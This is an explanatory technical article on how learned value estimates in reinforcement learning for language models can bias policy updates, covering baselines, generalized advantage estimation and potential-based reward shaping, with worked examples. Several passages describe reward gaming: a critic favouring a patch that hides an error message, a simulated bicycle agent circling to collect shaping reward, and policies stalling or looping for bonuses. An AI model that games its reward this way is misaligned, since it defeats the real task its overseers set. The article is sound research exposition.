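# Learned value estimates and sparse rewards in reinforcement learning: how inaccurate estimates mislead a policy

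## Sparse rewards, value estimates and why one is used for the other

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a grader scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. Researchers have applied the method to board games and simulated robots for decades, and it is now a standard stage in training large language models, especially for mathematics, programming and tool use. In much of this training the reward is sparse, meaning that the system receives only a single score at the end of a long attempt. A value estimate is a learned prediction of that score, updated as the attempt proceeds. The prediction can be wrong, but it can provide feedback at every step, before the outcome is known or even in place of it.

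### One score for thousands of steps

Suppose a language model has to fix a bug in a large program. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes training problems of this sort: a bug report from a real project, the faulty code, and unit tests that the code fails at least in part. The model searches the files, guesses the cause, edits the code, tries another approach, edits again, and submits its work after perhaps 3,000 steps. It receives a reward of 1 if the code then passes every test and 0 otherwise.

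The *policy* is the model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. An *action* can be as small as one token (a word or a piece of one) or as large as a whole edit or command. The *state* is all the information the policy has when it picks an action: the bug report, the open files and its own notes so far. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from bug report to final tests. The score from the tests is a *verified reward*, because it comes from checking the outcome. The *return* is the total reward from a given step to the end of the rollout. In this task only the last step gives a reward, so the return is the same from step 1 as from step 2,999.

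Giving every step in a rollout the same final score makes it hard to tell which steps helped and which did harm. A rollout of 3,000 steps can score 0 because one careless edit broke a function elsewhere, even if the other 2,999 steps were sound. A rollout that scores 1 may have spent its first thousand steps in the wrong file. Working out which actions deserve the credit or blame is the *credit assignment problem*, a name that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, trace to Marvin Minsky's 1961 work. The problem is still open. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the problem in language models, counts 56 methods for deciding which tokens, reasoning steps or tool calls were responsible for a final result.

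The crudest method is to give all 3,000 steps the same credit and rely on a large number of rollouts. Over enough rollouts, actions that help will appear more often in rollouts that pass than in those that fail. This method is noisy, and the noise gets worse as tasks get longer because, as Schulman and colleagues point out, the effect of any one action mixes with the effects of the actions before and after it.

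### True value, value estimate and advantage

Imagine stopping the rollout at step 1,200 and letting the current policy finish the job from there a great many times. The average return over all those endings is the state's *true value*. With pass-or-fail rewards it is simply the chance of success. In symbols, V(s) is the average return when the policy continues from state s, and Q(s, a) is the average return when it first takes action a and then continues as usual. The *advantage* of the action is the difference:

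A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Say the policy at step 1,200 has two options. It can repair the date parser that causes the bug, after which 70% of continuations pass the tests. Or it can patch the symptom in the file where the error shows up, after which 20% pass. It picks the repair 40% of the time. The true value of the state is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40, so the advantage of the repair is +0.30 and the advantage of the patch is −0.20. An action's advantage can therefore be negative in a rollout that passes or positive in one that fails.

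The true value V(s) is unknown during training, so a network called the *critic* learns to predict it. Its prediction is a *value estimate*, written V̂(s). True value depends on the policy as well as the state, so it changes as the policy changes. When the policy gets better at repairing parsers, the true value at step 1,200 rises and earlier estimates of it are out of date.

### Waiting for the outcome, or revising the forecast

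There are two basic ways to estimate the value of a state. A *Monte Carlo estimate* averages finished outcomes. If 40 of 100 continuations from step 1,200 pass, the value is about 0.40. This estimate is unbiased, but it is slow because every continuation has to run to the end, and it is very noisy with only one or two continuations. *Bootstrapping* replaces the outcome that has not yet arrived with the value estimate of a later state.

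Richard Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, illustrated the difference between learning from final outcomes and learning from later predictions with a weatherman who forecasts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday he gives rain a 50% chance, and on Tuesday 75%. The conventional approach is to wait until Saturday and then correct Monday's forecast up or down, depending on whether it rained. Sutton's alternative makes a correction on Tuesday, raising the forecast for days like Monday, because Tuesday's forecast rests on more evidence. He noted that Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program already worked this way, adjusting its evaluation of one position using its evaluation of the next.

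*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a driver who leaves the highway 20 minutes into the trip home and expects to need 15 more. A slow truck then blocks the road, and the trip takes 43 minutes in all. The Monte Carlo correction to the forecast at the exit is 8 minutes (23 actual against 15 expected), and it can't be calculated until the driver is home. Bootstrapping needs only the next forecast. Ten minutes after the exit, stuck behind the truck, the driver has raised the expected total from 35 minutes to 40, so the bootstrapped correction to the earlier forecast is 5 minutes.

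Neither correction is quite right. The 8-minute correction uses the observed outcome, so it includes the delay from a truck that, according to the chapter, was probably just bad luck. The 5-minute correction uses bootstrapping, so it includes any error in the later forecast, which was still 3 minutes short. If the weatherman's Tuesday forecast came from a broken barometer, it would move Monday's forecast in the wrong direction, and only Saturday's actual weather could correct it.

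Sutton was writing about learning to predict. In reinforcement learning, the same substitution can occur both in training the critic and in computing the advantages that train the policy. In the second case, an inaccurate value estimate changes what the system does.

### From advantage to update

Language models mostly learn through *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on training language models, reduces them to one line:

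Δθ ∝ Ψₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ denotes the parameters, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gives the action it took at step t. The gradient ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes this action more likely. Ψₜ is the action's score, a single number. The update makes the action more likely if Ψₜ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger magnitude gives a larger change.

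Nearly all the disagreement is about what to use for Ψₜ. The plain return is allowed, but with scores of 0 and 1 the policy learns nothing from a failure, and every action in a success becomes more likely, including the wasted ones. Subtracting a *baseline*, a reference level for the return, reduces the noise. Schulman and colleagues list six admissible choices and recommend the advantage, which gives almost the lowest noise possible. Using it makes an action more likely if it does better than the policy's own average and less likely if it does worse. The true advantage is unknown, so every practical method has to estimate it, and the two best-known methods do so in quite different ways.

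Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, uses a critic. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, train it alongside the policy by shrinking the squared gap between its predictions and a target return. The simplest advantage that a critic can provide compares two neighbouring states:

Âₜ = rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward at step t, zero almost everywhere in the bug-fixing task. If the predicted chance of success rises from 0.40 to 0.55 after an edit, the edit gets +0.15. PPO usually blends such one-step differences with the observed outcome, by a formula called generalized advantage estimation. It also limits each update. Once an action's probability has moved by a set proportion (20%, say) in the direction its advantage favours, the objective offers no gain for moving it further.

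The critic is expensive. For a language model it is typically another network of about the policy's own size, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out, and when only the last token receives a score, making it accurate at every token is hard. DeepSeek's answer in that paper was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which drops the critic. The policy attempts the same problem several times, and each rollout's advantage is its reward measured against the group:

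Âᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

*DeepSeek-R1* used 16 rollouts per question. If 4 of 16 attempts at the bug pass the tests, the mean reward is 0.25, and each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The group mean is in effect a Monte Carlo estimate of the starting state's value, so GRPO still has a reference level, but it has no estimates for the intermediate states. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so the good search in a failed attempt is penalized as much as the careless edit.

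### Baseline, bootstrap target, reward

Training can use a critic's output in three ways, and an error does different damage in each. Suppose that at step 1,200 in the earlier example, the policy chooses the bad option, the patch, and the true value drops from 0.40 to 0.20. The critic's estimate is correct for the state before the patch but is 0.60 for the state after it, because the code now looks tidy and the error message is gone. The final tests then fail.

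When the value estimate is used *as a baseline*, the algorithm subtracts the estimate for the state before the action from the return the rollout earned. The patch gets 0 − 0.40 = −0.40. The mistaken 0.60 does not affect this result, because the return came from the tests.

*As a bootstrap target*, the estimate for the state after the action replaces the outcome. The patch's estimated advantage is then 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20, while its true advantage is −0.20. Because the sign is wrong, training makes the patch more likely instead of less.

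When the estimate is used *as a reward in itself*, it is added to the total that the policy learns to maximize. If training gives a reward of 0.60 for reaching the tidy-looking state, the rollout keeps that reward even though the tests fail. This changes the goal of training, because a policy can score well by finding states that the critic overrates. With a baseline or a bootstrap target, the goal is still to pass the tests, however badly the critic may misdirect the search.

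Rewards for intermediate steps often come from a *process reward model*, which scores those steps. *DeepSeekMath* tested a version of GRPO in which such a model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it. Some process reward models are not value estimates, because they judge whether a step is correct rather than whether the attempt will succeed.

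### The Sutskever–Patel exchange

Researchers disagree about whether language models need learned value estimates. Ilya Sutskever discussed how these models are trained without them in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released on November 25, 2025. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024 and then founded Safe Superintelligence (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He described current practice as naive. A model takes thousands or hundreds of thousands of actions, a grader scores the solution, and that score becomes the training signal for every action. On a long task, the model learns nothing until it has proposed an answer.

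A value function, which assigns values to states, would give a model a training signal before it finishes a task. Sutskever's first example was chess, where a player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong without playing the game to the end. His second was closer to what language models do. A model tries an approach to a mathematics or programming problem and concludes after a thousand steps that it is a dead end. Long before the model has a finished solution, Sutskever would send a signal back to the moment when it chose that approach, so that it avoids the choice next time.

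Both examples assume the judgment is right. Chess players sometimes give up pieces on purpose, and a critic that had learned only that losing material is bad would penalize a winning sacrifice. A model can also abandon an approach that would have worked in another fifty steps. In the second example, one-step differences would penalize the action at which V̂ fell, a thousand steps after the decision that caused the problem. To penalize that decision, either the advantage has to add up the changes over the whole stretch, or the critic has to learn to give low values to the states just after the decision.

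Patel objected, citing the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, that the space of possible trajectories is so wide that a mapping from a half-finished attempt to a value may be hard to learn. He added that in coding, a model will often have a wrong idea, go back and change something. Sutskever replied that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning", which he thought could learn the mapping even though it might be difficult. He expected value functions to come into use, if they had not already, but offered no measurements to support this.

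Patel's point about backtracking is a good one, but a state that contains a wrong idea still has a definite true value, which is the share of continuations that pass, including those in which the policy notices the mistake and recovers. Backtracking makes this value hard to predict, because the critic has to judge how likely this particular policy is to catch this particular error, as well as how good the work looks so far. Whether critics can do that in practice is an empirical question.

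Later in the interview, Sutskever qualified his claim, saying that value functions should make reinforcement learning more efficient but that anything they make possible can also be done without them, "just more slowly". He thought the more fundamental problem was that models generalize far worse than people do.

The size of the slowdown depends on the task. If a policy fixes a certain bug once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 625 groups of 16 rollouts will contain a pass. GRPO learns nothing from the other groups, because every reward in them equals the mean. A critic doesn't automatically solve this, since almost all the rewards in its training data for that bug are zero. It can help only if what it learned about progress on other problems carries over to this one.

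## Mathematical results on when a wrong value estimate biases the policy update

For each of the three uses of a value estimate (as a baseline, a bootstrap target or a reward), a proof of a few lines shows how errors affect the *expected* update, which is the average update over all the rollouts that the current policy might produce. An update is *biased* when this average differs from the true gradient, the direction that raises the policy's average return fastest. More rollouts don't reduce bias, but they do reduce noise, which is the scatter of individual updates around their average.

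### A wrong baseline cancels on average

When the critic supplies a baseline, the score of an action is the observed return minus b(s), the estimate for the state before the action. The baseline's contribution to the expected update is b(s) times the average of ∇ log π(a | s) over the policy's own choices, with a minus sign in front. That product is always zero:

b(s) Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

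The first step works because the gradient of log π(a | s) is the gradient of π(a | s) divided by π(a | s), so π(a | s) cancels. The last works because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, and the gradient of a constant is zero. b(s) can be inaccurate, as long as it is the same number whichever action the policy picks. Schulman and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, in which the baseline may depend on every state and action up to the moment of choice.

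In the bug-fixing example, the policy chooses the repair 40% of the time and the patch 60% of the time. The repair leads to success in 70% of continuations, and the patch in 20%. If a single parameter θ controls the choice, as in logistic regression, and a higher θ makes the repair more likely, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.6 for the repair and −0.4 for the patch. Using each option's average return (0.70 for the repair and 0.20 for the patch) removes the randomness of the final tests. With the correct baseline of 0.40, choosing the repair moves θ by 0.6 × 0.30 = +0.18, and choosing the patch moves it by −0.4 × −0.20 = +0.08. The average, weighted 40 to 60, is +0.12.

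If the baseline is instead 5, an impossible value for a probability, choosing the repair moves θ by −2.58 and choosing the patch moves it by +1.92. The weighted average is still +0.12, but the two possible updates are now 45 times further apart, and every update after a repair makes the repair *less* likely. The average is correct only because updates after a patch move θ the other way and are more common.

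It is easy to accidentally break the condition that the baseline must not depend on the action. If a programmer fits the critic to a batch of rollouts and then uses it to compute advantages for the same batch, the critic's estimates depend on how each action turned out. Schulman and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the critic fits the batch so closely that every one-step difference is zero, and so is the policy update. They therefore compute the policy update with the old critic and refit the critic afterwards. GRPO also breaks the condition, since the group mean includes the rollout's own reward, but the effect is small. With 16 rollouts, subtracting the group mean from a rollout's reward gives exactly 15/16 of the result of subtracting the mean of the other 15 rewards, so the update (before GRPO divides by the standard deviation) is slightly smaller but has the same direction.

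### A baseline can still change which policy training reaches

The proof covers a single update, but training consists of many, and each one changes the policy that generates the next rollouts. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) showed that this matters. Its simplest example is a bandit, a task with a single decision, in which one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. With a fixed baseline of −1, the bad action gets a score of 0 − (−1) = +1, so choosing it makes it more likely. A run that picks the bad action a few times early on will pick it more often afterwards, and may never try the good action again. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on the bad action, with the highest rate at the largest step size. Chung, Thomas and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed negative baseline, the chance of choosing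 the bad action forever is above zero.

Chung and colleagues call this behaviour *committal*. A high baseline has the opposite effect, because most actions then score below zero and the policy keeps moving away from the action it just took. To rule out noise as the explanation, they took a task with three actions, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and shifted the baseline that minimizes the variance of the update by one half in each direction, which gives the same variance either way. The starting policy chose the best action less than 1% of the time. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline ended on the action with reward 0.7, while all 15 with the higher baseline reached the best action, though sometimes more slowly. Even the minimum-variance baseline sent some runs to the wrong action. They prove that this can happen and give a noisier baseline with which the policy reaches the best action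 with probability 1. This baseline lies between the best and second-best rewards, so every update favours the best action.

The same pattern appeared in a small maze of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, the best one in the room furthest from the start. The experiment used exact action values, so only the baseline differed between conditions. With the baseline shifted down by 1, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Agents with higher baselines earned more reward, although they had not fully converged to the best policy when the experiment ended.

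It is less certain how far these results apply to training language models. The convergence proofs are for the *natural* policy gradient, which in these bandit tasks divides each step by the probability of the chosen action, so rare actions cause very large updates. For the ordinary policy gradient on the two-action task, Chung and colleagues proved that training eventually reaches the good action, though in their experiments the policy could stay near the bad one for a long time. PPO, which limits each update, doesn't exactly match either method.

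The most common baseline, the state's value, made every run in the three-action task converge to the best action, even though it does not minimize the variance. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) then proved that natural policy gradient with this baseline converges to a globally optimal policy, with the remaining shortfall shrinking in proportion to 1/t after t updates. In that setting, the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so noise reduction can't be the reason it works. According to the paper, the baseline works because it makes the updates less aggressive.

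The direction of a critic's error therefore matters even in the safest of its uses, and underestimates are more dangerous. Pass-or-fail rewards offer some protection. As long as the estimate stays between 0 and 1, a failed rollout can't receive a positive score and a successful one can't receive a negative score. But if the critic's output is unrestricted, its estimate can fall below zero, and a failed rollout then receives a positive score as if it had succeeded.

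### How a bootstrapped error enters the advantage

A baseline reduces noise, but the policy still has to wait for the final tests. To get feedback earlier, the algorithm has to bootstrap, and most implementations of PPO do so through generalized advantage estimation, or GAE. Its building block is the one-step difference

δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. GAE adds up all the one-step differences from step t onwards, giving less weight to the later ones:

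Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 only the first term remains, so the advantage is the one-step difference. At λ = 1 each later estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave the observed return minus V̂(sₜ). Values in between mix the two. Schulman and colleagues derive the formula as a weighted average of estimates that use observed rewards for one step, two steps and so on, then the critic's estimate for the rest.

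To see what an inaccurate critic does, write its estimate as V̂(s) = V(s) + e(s), the true value plus an error. Each δ then contains an extra γe(sₜ₊₁) − e(sₜ). The error at a state l steps ahead therefore enters the sum twice. It enters with weight γˡλˡ⁻¹ as the target of the step leading into that state, and with weight −γˡλˡ as the starting point of the step leading out of it. Adding these gives

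error in Âₜ = −e(sₜ) + (1 − λ) Σ γˡλˡ⁻¹ e(sₜ₊ₗ), summed over l = 1, 2, 3, …

The first part, −e(sₜ), is the error at the state where the policy chooses an action. It is the same for every action, so it acts as a baseline and averages out by the proof above. The second part biases the update. It contains errors at states the policy reaches after acting. Different actions lead to different states, so these errors can make one action look better than another, and the baseline proof doesn't apply. The second part is multiplied by (1 − λ), so it vanishes at λ = 1. It also vanishes at any λ if the critic is exact.

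Schulman and colleagues point out that a discount factor γ below 1 biases the update relative to the undiscounted goal even with a perfect critic, because it undervalues late rewards. If the only reward comes after 3,000 steps, a discount of 0.99 would reduce it to almost nothing at the start of the rollout. γ is 1 in the rest of this discussion.

With γ = 1 and a long rollout, the weights (1 − λ)λˡ⁻¹ add up to nearly 1, so the biased part is roughly a weighted average of the critic's errors over the coming states. The average reaches about 1/(1 − λ) steps ahead, which is 20 steps at λ = 0.95 and 100 at λ = 0.99. An error in one isolated state therefore adds little bias at either setting. An error that stays constant over the next 60 steps causes about 95% as much bias at λ = 0.95 as it would at λ = 0, and about 45% as much at λ = 0.99.

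Even a uniform error can bias the policy update when actions lead to rollouts of different lengths. Suppose the critic is too optimistic by 0.2 at every unfinished state, while a finished rollout has no future reward and so no error. An action followed by n more unfinished states then gains 0.2 × (1 − λⁿ). At λ = 0.95, this bonus is about 0.05 for 5 remaining states and 0.20 for 100. The update therefore favours prolonging the rollout if the critic is optimistic and ending it early if the critic is pessimistic.

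### A critic that ranks two actions the wrong way

In a simple example, a policy chooses A or B equally often from a start state. Continuations succeed 60% of the time after A and 40% of the time after B. The critic correctly estimates the start state's value as 0.5, but it estimates 0.45 for the state after A and 0.55 for the state after B. A might be a rewrite that leaves the code temporarily broken, and B a neat patch that hides the error message.

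The true advantages are +0.10 for A and −0.10 for B. At λ = 0, the estimated advantages are 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05 for A and 0.55 − 0.50 = +0.05 for B. Both signs are wrong, so training makes B, the worse action, more likely.

At λ = 0.95, the result depends on how long the mistake lasts. Suppose the critic remains 0.15 too low at every one of the n intermediate states between A and the end. A's expected advantage is then

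0.10 − 0.15 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

With n = 10 intermediate states, A's expected advantage is about +0.04, which is too small but has the right sign. It becomes negative from n = 22 on, when 0.95ⁿ is below one third, and for very long rollouts it approaches −0.05, its value at λ = 0. B's expected advantage has the same size and the opposite sign.

| Intermediate states (n) | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
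|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.050 | +0.066 | +0.093 | +0.100 |
| 22 | −0.050 | −0.001 | +0.070 | +0.100 |
| 100 | −0.050 | −0.049 | +0.005 | +0.100 |
| 1,000 | −0.050 | −0.050 | −0.050 | +0.100 |

*Expected advantage of action A, whose true advantage is +0.10, when the critic's error of −0.15 persists to the end.*

At λ = 0.99 the sign reverses at 110 intermediate states, and at λ = 0.999 it reverses at about 1,100. A λ setting that gives the correct sign in a game of 20 moves can therefore give the wrong one in a rollout of a thousand tokens.

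The assumption that the error never shrinks is pessimistic, because in many tasks the value is easier to estimate near the end, when the code compiles or the answer has been written. If the error lasted only 10 states and then disappeared, A's expected advantage at λ = 0.95 would stay at about +0.04 however long the rollout was. Researchers have to measure how long errors last in practice.

The size of the error is also a poor guide to the harm. Suppose a different critic values the states after A and B at 0.90 and 0.70. Both values are wrong by 0.30, twice the error in the original example. At λ = 0 the actions get advantages of +0.40 and +0.20, and the gap of 0.20 matches the true gap. The shared error acts like a baseline, so the expected update is correct. At λ = 0 the update favors the wrong action only when the critic's errors differ by enough to reverse the true difference between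 the actions. This happens in the original example, where the errors differ by 0.30 and the actions by only 0.20.

Longer tasks make it harder for a critic to rank steps correctly. If an attempt takes 3,000 steps, most single steps change the chance of success very little, perhaps by a thousandth. A critic accurate to within 0.05 can still misrank many of those steps unless its errors at neighbouring states are nearly equal. Critics normally learn by minimizing the squared error of their predictions, which doesn't directly target the differences in value between neighbouring states. Schulman and colleagues left open the question of exactly how errors in the value estimate relate to errors in the policy gradient, and suggested that answering it might lead to a better-matched training objective for critics.

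Bias worries theorists more than noise does because, even with unlimited rollouts, a biased update can fail to converge or can converge to a policy that isn't locally optimal. In the example, if the critic stayed the same, a million rollouts at λ = 0 would only make the wrong sign more certain. In practice, the critic keeps learning, and it may correct its estimates as outcomes come in, or its errors may grow over repeated updates.

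### When an approximate critic gives the exact gradient

There is one well-known case in which a learned estimate can replace the outcome without biasing the update, although the estimate is wrong. In 1999 Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, considered an estimate f(s, a) of the action value Q(s, a), with its own parameters w. They proved that using f in place of Q gives the exact gradient under two conditions. The first is that f is *compatible* with the policy:

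∇_w f(s, a) = ∇_θ log π(a | s)

The first condition, compatibility, is that changing a parameter of the estimate f affects its output in the same way that changing the matching parameter of the policy affects the log-probability of the action. The second condition is that f has been trained until adjusting its parameters w no longer reduces the squared error, averaged over the states and actions the policy visits. At that point the average of (Q − f) ∇_w f is zero. Because of compatibility, the average of (Q − f) ∇_θ log π is also zero, and this average is the bias that using f in place of Q would cause. The estimate still has errors, but they do not bias the policy update.

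In the two-action example with a single parameter θ, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so a compatible estimate f has the form 0.5w for A and −0.5w for B. Fitting it to the true values of 0.6 and 0.4 gives w = 0.2, so f is +0.1 for A and −0.1 for B. Both numbers are 0.5 too low as predictions of success, but they are exactly the two advantages. Sutton and colleagues note that, in general, a compatible estimate has to get the relative value of the actions in each state right, but can ignore the absolute level and the variation from state to state. They also used the result to prove, for the first time, that a form of policy iteration with function approximation converges to a locally optimal policy.

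The theorem gives little assurance that policy updates are unbiased in language model training. In a footnote, Sutton and colleagues report a remark by the control theorist John Tsitsiklis that an estimate linear in the policy's gradient features may be the only compatible kind. The critics used in PPO are deep networks that estimate V(s), with no such link to the policy's parameters. The true values also change with every policy update, so the second condition rarely holds for long. Schulman and colleagues add that compatibility does not show how to use the order of events to improve advantage estimates, which is the purpose of GAE.

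### What it costs to wait for outcomes

Setting λ to 1 removes the bias, and so does dropping the critic as GRPO does. The price is noise, and for the two-action example it is easy to calculate. With m rollouts after each action, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

√((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / m) = √(0.48 / m)

For the true difference of 0.2 to be two standard errors, m must be 48 rollouts per action. Telling two actions apart at a single decision therefore takes 96 rollouts, even when the gap between them is this large. With success chances of 0.51 and 0.49, it would take about 5,000 rollouts per action.

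With only 8 rollouts after each action, A does worse than B about 14% of the time, which points the update the wrong way, and ties with it another 14%. Each new sample is still more likely to be right than wrong, so over many updates the policy moves in the correct direction, whereas the faulty critic at λ = 0 points the update the wrong way every time.

One rollout of 3,000 steps provides some evidence about every decision in it, so training doesn't have to evaluate each decision separately, but the decisions also add noise to one another. Jang (2026) works through the case of a single reward at the end in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, a correction to an earlier podcast appearance. The update is that reward multiplied by a sum of T terms, one for each token. Its variance contains T separate variances and T(T − 1)/2 covariances between pairs of tokens, which for 3,000 tokens is about 4.5 million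 pairs. In the worst case, where the covariances are mostly positive, the variance grows with the square of the length. A baseline reduces the noise, but this growth shows why people keep trying to get useful feedback from a critic before the end.

Small advantages are difficult for both approaches. When the gap between two actions shrinks tenfold, the number of rollouts needed to detect it rises about a hundredfold, while the tolerable difference between the critic's errors at λ = 0 shrinks tenfold. A critic that generalizes well can be the better choice because it can learn from thousands of other states that hidden errors tend to cause failures later. But if the critic has learned to equate tidy code with good code, waiting for the tests is safer.

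### Value estimates paid out as rewards

A trainer can also add the critic's estimate to the reward. Extra rewards for partial progress are called *shaping*, a term from animal training. Parr's lecture notes, *Shaping* (2024), use the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. Its trainer rewards it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, because a dog left to itself might never complete the errand and so never earn a reward.

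Rewarding the policy with a critic's estimate V̂(s) at every step can favor stalling over finishing the task, even if the critic is perfect. Suppose the policy reaches a state with a true success chance of 0.6. Submitting the work now earns 0.6 on average. Rereading the same file for 100 steps earns a total of 60 without changing the chance of success, whereas solving the problem earns at most 1.

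In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

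In the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with a path of four positions leading to a goal. Each move along the path gives a reward of −1, and the last move, into the goal, gives 100. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move along the path. Moving forward one position and back now gives +2 and −1, a net gain of 1. An agent that keeps repeating this can collect more reward than it would from any direct trip to the goal.

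The remedy is to take the bonus back when the agent leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. Choose any function Φ(s), called the *potential*, and for each move from s to s′ add the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On Klassen's path, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 add 3 to the reward for each move forward and subtract 3 for each move back. Going forward and back still lowers the total reward by 2, as it did before shaping.

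The proof is a matter of adding up. Along a rollout from state s to the end, the discounted extra rewards are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), then γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. Every intermediate potential appears once with each sign and cancels. What remains is −Φ(s) plus a discounted potential for the final state, which the designer sets to zero. So the shaped return is the original return minus Φ(s), whatever happened in between, and for every policy

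Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

A′(s, a) = A(s, a)

The best action in each state is the same as before, and so is the full ranking of policies. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) contains a similar proof for tasks that never end, where the last term disappears if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about the task's rewards and dynamics, only extra rewards of this form are certain to preserve the best policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rescaling the reward by a positive factor or adding a constant is also allowed. It also corrects a common misreading by pointing out that single moves around a loop may still earn a positive bonus, although no policy can raise its total by looping.

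However inaccurate the potential is, the extra rewards add up to the same total on every route from a given state to the end. In the bug-fixing task, the critic's estimate is 0.40 for the state before the bad patch and 0.60 for the tidy-looking state after it. If the critic's estimate is the potential, the patch earns a bonus of +0.20. When the tests then fail, the last step adds −0.60, so the extra rewards total −0.40.

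Setting the final potential to zero is essential here, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also stresses. If the program does not subtract the last 0.60, the return of a failed rollout that ends in an overrated state still includes it, which changes the goal of training.

A critic's estimates also change during training, which does no harm by itself. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee in 2012 to potentials that depend on time, Φ(s, t). The cancellation still works if each step subtracts exactly what the previous step added. If 0.60 was added on arrival at a state and an update then lowered the critic's estimate to 0.50, subtracting only 0.50 would leave the rollout with 0.10 too much reward. Potentials that depend on the action as well as the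 state are riskier. The same paper cites 2022 work by Behboudian and colleagues, who found that a published method for turning arbitrary rewards into such potentials can change which policy is best.

Many schemes for rewarding intermediate steps in language models, including some that use process reward models, don't have this form, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

### What the shaping theorem leaves open

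For an algorithm that uses complete returns, potential-based shaping is equivalent to subtracting a baseline, because the shaped return from state s is the original return minus Φ(s). Shaping therefore doesn't bias the policy update, for the same reason a baseline doesn't. It also doesn't provide earlier feedback, since the update still has to wait for the full return.

GAE gives early feedback by weighting the first shaped rewards more heavily than later ones. Schulman and colleagues show that the GAE advantage is exactly the sum of the shaped rewards, with the critic's estimate as the potential and an additional discount of λ per step. In the two-action example, choosing A earns −0.05 immediately. The later rewards on that branch average +0.15, because 60% of the continuations succeed from a state the critic valued at 0.45. The total is +0.10, the true advantage. At λ = 1 the update uses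 the whole sum and correctly favors A. At λ = 0 it uses only the −0.05 and pushes the policy away from A. If the +0.15 arrives a hundred steps later, even λ = 0.95 removes nearly all of it. The shaping guarantee requires the full sum, so it doesn't apply when λ is less than 1.

Klassen points out that if the potential Φ equals the value function of the best policy, the shaped value of every state under that policy is zero. An agent can then find the best action by looking one step ahead. This is the strongest theoretical argument for learned values, because it means that when a reward is delayed by 3,000 steps, a good critic can provide immediate feedback at each step.

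A poor potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but finding that policy may take much longer. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* makes this point and mentions a known result that helps explain it. For an agent that stores its action values in a table, shaping has the same effect as initializing the table with Φ. If these initial values are bad, the agent explores the wrong places until experience overwrites them. On large problems, even sensible potentials may help only a little. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared them with ordinary shaping rewards on a humanoid robot and found that they sped up learning only marginally, though they were much less sensitive to how the designers scaled them.

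The theorem also applies only to optimal policies, and training runs on hard tasks usually stop well short of one. Two runs with the same optimum can have very different policies after the same number of rollouts. If a misleading potential keeps the policy from reaching the successful rollouts it needs to improve, it helps little in practice that the optimal policy is unchanged.

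## Experiments in games and simulated control

The proofs show which errors can mislead a policy, but not how large those errors are in a trained critic. Researchers can measure them in video games and simulated robotics, where rollouts take little compute, by comparing the critic's output with accurate Monte Carlo estimates. Most of the experiments below date from before 2025 and used networks much smaller than a language model, so their measurements are outdated. The causes of the errors remain more relevant, and some of them also occur in language model training.

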